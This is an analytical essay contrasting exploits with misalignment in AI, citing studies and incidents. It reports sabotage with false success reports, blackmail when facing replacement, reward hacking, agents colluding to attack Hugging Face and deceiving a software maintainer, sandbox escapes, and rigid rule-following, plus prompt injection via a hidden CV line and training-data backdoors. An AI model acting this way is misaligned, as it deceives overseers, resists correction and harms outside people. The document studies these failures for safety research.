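The Marines who crept up on DARPA's detector under a cardboard box were using an exploit. In an exploit, an outside party makes a system fail by choosing its inputs or tampering with its training. Misalignment can happen without an outside party, because a system can acquire the wrong objective in training even when its developers mean well. It then applies whatever skill it has to that objective. An armed force that has learned to defend against exploits has therefore learned only part of what it needs to deal with misalignment.

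### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs access to the system's inputs or training data, enough knowledge to find an input that works, and a motive. Denying any of these helps the defender, but in RAND's tests restricting access helped more than keeping the model secret. Patches that hid a Jeep when researchers inserted them into the images digitally were much less effective once printed, whereas attackers without knowledge of the model could still do most of the damage to a classifier's accuracy. Motive is harder to measure, but few people will spend money on fooling a system if they gain nothing when it fails.

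Misalignment involves no attacker to lock out or deter, but the same is true of accidents like Patriot's clock error. The difference is that the clock error made Patriot worse at tracking missiles, whereas the agent that ran past its coin was still good at obstacle courses and used that skill to reach the wrong place.

Operators can still deny access, but to the system itself instead of to an enemy. CNAS observes that organisations already do this. Models that analyse intelligence have access to limited data, and models that help plan operations have no authority to carry them out. Keeping a capable agent off a network removes much of the reason for having one, whereas keeping an enemy out usually has little effect on the defender's performance. CNAS reports that the pressure to relax such limits is growing as models improve.

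### How training can produce the wrong objective

In *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, developers reward a proxy for what they want, and the system learns to produce the proxy. CNAS gives the example of a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp objects. People watched it through a camera and rewarded attempts that looked successful. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. More practice under the same conditions would have reinforced this behavior because the fault lay in the reward, which a second camera might have fixed.

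In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. The agent that learned "go right" instead of "get the coin" was rewarded for reaching the coin, as its developers intended, but both objectives earned the same reward in the training levels. Training it on a modest number of levels with the coin elsewhere would probably have helped, but a million more with the coin at the right-hand end would not have. CNAS suggests that a military system trained for tactical success could similarly learn to pursue it without regard for escalation.

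Neither the arm nor the agent was lying, since neither had any concept of deception. Frontier models, however, have learned from a great deal of human writing about deception. Developers also increasingly train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. CNAS also describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on one kind of task became more likely to engage in sabotage and deception on others. This wider misconduct did not develop when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. So what a model learns from cheating seems to depend partly on whether its training presents cheating as wrong, a problem that did not arise with Patriot.

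### Three differences from ordinary unreliability

CNAS argues that misalignment differs from unreliability in three ways: better capabilities can make the results worse, tests can miss the fault, and errors are more likely to compound. All three are plausible, but each also applies to some failures of systems that have no objective.

The claim about capability is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose 10 per cent of the targets a weapon system chooses are wrong, and it hits 60 per cent of the targets it fires at. In 100 shots, it hits 6 wrong targets on average. If engineers raise the hit rate to 95 per cent and change nothing else, the average rises to 9.5.

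| Hit rate | Shots fired | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 54 | 6 |
| 95% | 100 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 63 | about 54 | about 6 |

The last row shows a limit to the claim that better aim does more harm. The claim holds if the force fires as many shots as before. If the force stops once it has hit as many right targets as before, it does the same harm with 37 fewer shots. The proportion of wrong hits is one in ten throughout.

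The arithmetic doesn't depend on why the 10 per cent are wrong, either. Patriot's interceptors worked in 2003 when they hit the Tornado and the F/A-18, and a less accurate missile might have missed. The cause matters when engineers improve the system's recognition instead of its aim. Sharper perception would reduce the number of wrong choices if they came from blurred photographs. But if the system had learned to look for canvas covers because the launchers in its training photographs happened to have them, sharper perception would help it find more lorries with canvas covers.

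According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made large gains in ability but had a pronounced tendency to reward hack, while later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. Greater capability can worsen the fault, as CNAS says, but it does not have to if developers work on the fault at the same time.

Tests can miss misalignment, just as they missed the Air Force program's weakness at a new angle until somebody changed the sensor. In this respect, the two cases differ only for models that may recognise a test and behave better during it.

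Errors compound more when they point the same way. If an agent takes 100 steps, each off by one metre forwards or backwards at random, the errors largely cancel, and the agent typically ends up about √100 = 10 metres from where it should be. If the errors all point the same way, it ends up 100 metres away. A misaligned system's errors tend to point the same way because they serve the same objective.

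But the errors in Patriot's clock also accumulated, because a rounding fault can be as consistent as a goal. The crew could reset the clock by restarting the system, however, and nothing in Patriot worked to stop them. By contrast, CNAS says that a misaligned system may be "more likely to actively counteract attempts at correction". This seems to be the part of the three differences that has no counterpart in the older cases. It is also a claim about behaviour, which researchers can look for.

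### The blackmail experiment and its sequel

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested how models in simulated companies would respond to the threat of being replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In a scenario involving an executive's affair, the design left a model only two real options, to accept replacement or to try blackmail.

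Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. The researchers concluded from the models' reasoning that the models had chosen harm deliberately, having "calculated it as the optimal path".

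The artificial setup that critics objected to makes it harder to say where the objective came from. The researchers had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, when real work usually offers other options. With an affair, a deadline and only one way to act, the scenario resembled a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step, and a model trained on human writing may have been continuing that story rather than protecting itself. CNAS mentions evidence that fictional machines such as HAL 9000 in the training data contribute to misalignment, which fits this explanation. The distinction would not matter to a blackmail victim, but it matters for prediction because behaviour that depends on story cues should disappear without them, while a settled objective should persist.

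Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and they describe new failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

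Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the transcript that the researchers analyse most closely, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, its colleagues would notice and restart it, so it secretly sabotaged the run and reported success. It admitted this only after the project lead asked direct questions. This is fairly clear evidence of a model working against correction. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

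The researchers warn against ranking the models on these figures. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version in which it would fail. The scenario also supplied the disagreement, since the simulated workspace contained messages in which the agent had already objected. But the scenario contained no instructions for the model to hide what it did.

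### Two incidents in July 2026

Simulations can't show whether anything similar happens with real targets, but it did happen twice in July 2026, both times during tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not be exploited. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and they found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. (METR evaluates AI models, and a researcher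 from Redwood Research worked with its staff on the investigation.) About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were supposed to be solving puzzles, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving them. From a paper about the benchmark, they inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR found that their attack on another company grew out of projects to fool the scorer, and that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get past.

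This looks like specification gaming on a very large scale. The developers wanted solved tasks but rewarded a passing score, and the agents pursued the score. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned work. At least one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

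METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They also let OpenAI redact non-public information, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. No one outside OpenAI seems to know how the tendency arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine, among other questions, whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. Training is the most likely cause, but this has not yet been established.

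The other case came to light on 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

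If one run was GPT-5.6 Sol's, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also can't say to what extent the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were part of a fictional test.

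AISI says the agent acted this way because it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in others it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to deceive people, so the agent had no such instruction.

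Calling this a goal of the agent's own is a stretch. The security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior", which he applies to the AISI case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term suggests a folk-tale genie who grants a wish exactly as worded and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. In the AISI runs, the agent pursued the objective the testers had set, but without the limits they had assumed. One can still call that misalignment if the intended objective was "solve the challenge without harming anyone", but the agent was not pursuing a different goal, as a disloyal officer would.

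Both incidents also began a little like the Patriot failures. The systems met conditions that nobody had prepared them for, in this case tasks that were or seemed impossible, and the people in charge found out late. But while Patriot's computer kept searching the wrong part of the sky, the agents tried another approach when one was blocked, without needing an enemy to direct them.

### Whether the failures are consistent enough to be goals

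A more general objection to talk of a system's own goals is that it makes these failures sound more orderly than they are. Frontier models make many errors that serve no purpose, and it's easy to remember only the few that look like plots.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic, tried to measure the order. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and looked at how its errors were distributed. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a high *bias*. A model whose answers scatter has a high *variance*. The two add up to the total error:

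error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means that the model fails in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction. The paper associates bias with misalignment and variance with "industrial accidents". Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

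They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions only partly explains the pattern. Model size had no such uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

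The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal would show the opposite pattern.

If frontier models mostly fail in this way, the warning from military AI seems to apply to them more directly, as a warning about accidents. But the match is weaker than the phrase "industrial accident" suggests, because erratic failure would make frontier models less like Patriot. Any Patriot battery that had run for 100 hours would have miscalculated the time by the same amount, so the Dhahran error was all bias. By this measure, an ordinary image classifier's errors are all bias too, because it gives the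 same label whenever it receives the same photograph. These older systems failed consistently without having goals, so high bias can't show that a system has a goal.

Nor does high variance show that a system lacks one. In the coding tasks, each automated check either passes or fails, and the formula becomes very simple. Suppose a model does the right thing with probability p, and score the right outcome as 1 and the wrong one as 0. Then:

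- the error is 1 − p;
- the squared bias is (1 − p)²;
- the variance is p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of exactly p, so for a yes-or-no outcome the measure equals the success rate. A model that blackmails somebody in 96 per cent of runs would score 0.04, and one that does so in 4 per cent of runs would score 0.96, even if its emails were just as cunning. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI, which would give a score of 0.79, yet one of its agents kept up a deception involving several invented people.

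The measure compares separate runs, so it is weak evidence of how organised the model is within a single run. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM argues that a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would count as extremely incoherent. He sees no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue goals against his interests. A commenter adds that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A patrol that deliberately varies its route to avoid ambush would also look incoherent.

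A reply from the paper's side concedes much of this. It accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion, proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agrees that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The finding about longer reasoning is also open to dispute. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

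The study still has some value as evidence. Another commenter under RobertM's post argues that a model with strong general abilities and a fixed wrong objective should fail the same way each time, as the agent in the obstacle courses did. Erratic failures are therefore a reason to think such objectives are less common, though he considers them extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replies that a model that schemes and hides its objective would appear as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. He is right if the scheming happens during the measurements. RobertM worries that it wouldn't, and no statistic computed from the measurements can show whether it would.

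They also disagree about where the technology is heading. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser, that very few possible systems of its kind are, and that developers should not expect one to become an optimiser "without considerable effort". RobertM answers that AI companies are making that effort because they want agents that can finish long and difficult projects. The incidents of July 2026 seem to support his view. The study's experiments date from the summer of 2025, and a year later hundreds of agents were dividing up work on a shared project over several days. But those agents were in contact with each other, so their agreement is not the same as hundreds of separate runs reaching the same result.

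A system could also become more dangerous as it becomes less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total triples from 1 to 3 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the product rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

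The study's findings about remedies may be its most useful part for the analogy. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Redundancy, which engineers have long used against random faults, therefore also works here, at least when the model is giving advice. It works less well for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't go back and repeat a step. It also does nothing about a badly chosen reward, since three copies of the robot arm would all have wrongly agreed that they had grasped the object. Hägele and colleagues expect errors from badly chosen rewards to matter relatively more if the rest of their picture is right.

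## Cases where attack and misalignment overlap

An exploit requires an outsider and misalignment does not, but one failure can involve both. A person who tampers with a model's training so that it pursues a harmful objective has carried out an exploit, and the result is a misaligned model. CNAS acknowledges that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one and that many of the same tools help against both. How useful the distinction remains depends on who supplies the harmful aim, who supplies the skill to carry it out, and which defence would work. The Marines who hid from DARPA's detector are a clearer case than others because they supplied both the aim and the skill, and a better detector would have stopped them.

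### Instructions hidden in a document

Suppose a recruiter's software asks a language model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the applicant has carried out a *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C uses this example to explain why the problem may be permanent.

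The older attack in his title is SQL injection. Some websites paste a visitor's text straight into a command written in the database language SQL, so a visitor who types SQL can read or change the whole database. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so the database cannot run it as an instruction.

A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize instructions, or scan for suspicious text. David C objects that these measures all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully removed the way SQL injection can be.

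His argument shows that developers can't offer a guarantee of the kind a parameterised query gives. It doesn't show how often attacks must succeed. A human secretary reads the boss's memos and strangers' letters with the same eyes, and seldom confuses the two. How seldom a model does so is a matter for measurement, and Anthropic publishes its measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report figures from three of the 2026 cards:

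| Model | Setting | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Agent operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser agent, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
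| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

The settings differ, so the rise from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent doesn't mean that the models got worse. The February figures also show that persistence matters, since the success rate rose from 17.8 per cent for one attempt to 78.6 per cent within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower observed rate suggests that the attacker failed every time on some test cases and succeeded early on others. A real attacker would look for cases where attacks succeed early.

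Attack success rates also vary greatly between developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a second-hand account of a later comparison by the security company Gray Swan, in which rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for a model from Nvidia. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

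Anthropic has partly shown that the NCSC was too pessimistic. Attacks that often worked in early 2026 rarely worked on its models by the summer. But by the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/129, or 2.3 per cent. That bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have reason to use different ones.

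A prompt injection redirects an agent to an outsider's aim but leaves it as capable as before. This is the main difference from the cardboard box, which made the detector worse at its job. The damage from a redirected agent therefore depends on what the agent can do, as it does with a misaligned agent. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old security problem in which an attacker tricks a highly privileged program into using its privileges for the attacker.

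He therefore prefers that developers assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage with ordinary software that the model can't override. In a simple version of this defence, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control.

Limits on access also contain a misaligned agent, but this rule imposes them only when untrusted text arrives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered coding tests without an outsider telling it to, so the rule would not have reduced its privileges.

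### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act much earlier, by planting documents that a developer will later use for training. The attacker usually wants to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as the data grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared,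 then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of that data, a share that earlier researchers had studied, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

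The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the researchers trained finished models further. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

These results make poisoning look much more practical than before, but they don't demonstrate a working attack on a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent carry out a plan might take many more documents. The models were small by frontier standards. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in initial training would survive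 developers' later safety training.

The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study of January 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted even after training on adversarial inputs meant to elicit it, and larger models were more likely to keep it. But the researchers did not plant the backdoors during initial training, so the study doesn't show whether backdoors planted at that stage survive. Another 2024 study found that backdoors planted during initial training to make models produce gibberish survived two common forms of later training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues call the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

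An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses its aim, but the model's competence in pursuing that aim comes from the developer's own training. After training, the aim is in the model's parameters, as an objective acquired by accident would be, and testers may have trouble telling the two apart. CNAS describes a similar pattern without an attacker. After models had learned to cheat on their training tasks, standard safety training made them appear aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but they remained misaligned on other tasks.

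Attacks and misalignment still require different prevention. Filtering data and checking its origin can keep out poisoned documents, but they don't fix a reward that reinforces cheating. Searching a finished model for hidden behaviour could help with both, though searchers have a more definite target when an attacker has planted a trigger.

### Images that a network accepts and a person would not

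Adversarial examples are the standard case of an exploit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that adversarial examples are also a case of misalignment between what a network classifies as a cat and what people call a cat.

For any class c, such as "cat", the paper defines the network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all images x that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence:

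PM = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. To sample the cat manifold, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network's confidence in "cat" passed the threshold. They repeated this many times and calculated in how many directions the resulting images varied, using a measure called the participation ratio:

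d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. If the three variances are 100, 1 and 1, d is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

For a standard network that classified 94.78 per cent of ordinary images correctly and had a robust accuracy of zero, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10. Another measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The paper's opening illustration mixes the two measures by comparing 3,060 with 20. The network therefore confidently labels an immense range of images as cats, and the sampled ones look like noise to a person. CLIP,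 a model trained to match images with text, gave a similar result. Its manifold for a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

This suggests why tiny changes can fool a network. If the images labelled "cat" fill nearly the whole space, then any photograph of a dog has some of them close by. The researchers made the idea precise for a simplified manifold, an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

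(D − d)/6

plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when one squares the difference, and each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds one such mismatch. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

Even a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker is usually allowed. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each of the 3,072 values allows a squared distance of at most about 3. The simplified model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but doesn't explain successful attacks by itself.

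The better evidence comes from 18 real networks with different levels of robust accuracy. As the researchers had predicted, more robust networks had manifolds with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. The squared distance from a random image to the manifold was about 600 where the dimension was lowest and fell towards zero where it was highest. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the figure for photographs. Their samples still mostly looked like noise, but in a few classes with unusually low dimensions, a person could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer.

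The correlation fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set includes every image it would accept, while the human set includes only natural photographs. People also recognise cats in cartoons and rough sketches, so the true human figure is probably higher than 10. It is unlikely to be near 3,060, because people don't see cats in noise.

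Misalignment in a classifier resembles misalignment of goals in one respect. A classifier rewarded for correct labels learns a rule that agrees with people on the training photographs but disagrees elsewhere, just as the obstacle-course agent's rule agreed with its developers' until somebody moved the coin. But the classifier doesn't pursue anything, so it won't search for the noise it would call a cat or resist being retrained. An attacker has to supply both the aim and the skill, and adversarial training or a less exposed camera is still the right sort of defence. The paper suggests that aligning values over all possible inputs may be even harder than aligning perception. That is plausible, but none of its experiments involve values.

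Attack and misalignment overlap more directly when one model grades another. Salvatore and colleagues point out that gibberish text can be used to attack language models, and they cite earlier work on fooling models that act as graders. If a system in training earns reward from such a grader, training encourages it to find outputs that the grader wrongly accepts, so it does the searching that an attacker would otherwise do. The robot arm similarly fooled its human graders by moving in front of the camera.

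### Safety rules that stop being safe

A model can also cause harm by sticking to a rule that its developers wanted it to learn. Choi and Kwon (2026) call this *brittle safety* in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. For example, a model that looks after computers should usually leave running processes alone, but doing so is harmful if one of them is ransomware encrypting the file server.

They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark and gave each to 12 language models twice, the second time with a short update that made the normally safe action harmful. The brittle safety rate is

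P(the model keeps its original choice after the update | that choice was right before it).

They did the same with 200 ordinary commonsense questions, to find out whether the models simply had trouble with updates. These are the results for five of the models and the average of all 12:

| Model | Safety dilemmas | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
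| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models did worse on the safety dilemmas, though for Qwen3-32B the difference is too small to mean much. Good performance on the original dilemmas did not protect the models. They did best on dilemmas about dividing scarce resources, choosing correctly 93.8 per cent of the time before the update, but that category also had the worst average brittle safety rate, at 37.5 per cent.

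Choi and Kwon also examined 121 written answers in which models had failed. Ten of the 11 models involved took the update into account in every answer and still kept to the rule. In 76 per cent of the answers, the model stated that it would refuse that kind of action regardless of the situation. People who checked a sample of the updates judged that 94.3 per cent worked as intended, so a few of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark.

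In this case, the developers give the model a rule with a good purpose, and nobody gives it a harmful aim. When circumstances change, the model understands the change but keeps following the rule. Choi and Kwon classify this as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, and the obvious remedy is similar: training on cases where following the rule no longer serves its purpose. They also tested an external check on the model's actions. In 24 agent scenarios, standard filters that looked only at the proposed action caught none of the mistakes, while a checker that also considered the state of the system caught all 24. The test was small and they designed the scenarios themselves, so the perfect score deserves some caution.

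The remedy may conflict with the defence against prompt injection. An attacker would also claim that circumstances have changed and that a normally forbidden action is now the safe one, and some of the failing models rejected the update as fabricated or manipulative. Training a model to distrust such messages may make it more brittle, while training it to adapt may make it easier to hijack. This trade-off can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both weaknesses in 2026. It was among the more brittle models, and VentureBeat reports that injections against it as a browser agent succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time without safeguards.

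### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When its developers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

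Newspapers around the world wrongly reported this as a test. Hamilton told the society soon afterwards that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done.

It remains a good illustration of a badly specified reward. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator forbids four of the strikes:

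| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | Points for approved strikes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty in the middle column stops one way of silencing the operator and leaves the other. The last column removes the incentive for both, because a drone that can't receive approval can't score. (It would create an incentive to forge approvals, if the drone had any means of doing so.)

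The developers introduce the harmful aim by mistake through the reward, and the drone learns the skill in training, so defences against outsiders would not help. The drone also wouldn't need a frontier model's general knowledge, or any idea of what an operator is. It could learn by trial and error that its score went up after it fired on the operator, but only if the simulation included an operator it could fire on. The table shows only which behaviour would score highest, and real training might never find it.

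### How much of the distinction survives

The distinction between attack and misalignment matters little for containing harm. An agent without access to a payment system can't misuse it, whether the problem is a hidden line in a CV, a poisoned document or a faulty reward.

The source of a harmful aim matters a great deal for prevention, because each source needs its own remedy. A developer who removed every hostile document and injected instruction would still have to fix the drone's reward. Only attackers adapt to a developer's corrections, although a model still in training may find another loophole after its reward is corrected.

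What testers can find also depends on whether they know the harmful aim. In an injection test, they write the harmful instruction themselves, so they know exactly what counts as success and can automate the search for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained an attacking model through self-play to find new weaknesses. With a backdoor, the person who planted it knows the aim, but the tester doesn't. With accidental misalignment, there may be nobody who knows the aim, and testers have to guess which situations would bring it out.

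They can do this for behaviour they already suspect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them off other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. That is a large improvement on a failure Anthropic knew to look for. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

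Both narrow systems, including military ones, and frontier models can be exploited or misaligned. The robot arm was a narrow system with the wrong objective, and a frontier model that obeys a hidden line in a CV has been exploited. Frontier models differ in how much skill they can apply to whichever aim they end up pursuing, so a hijacked agent can carry out a plan, while a hijacked image classifier gives a wrong label.

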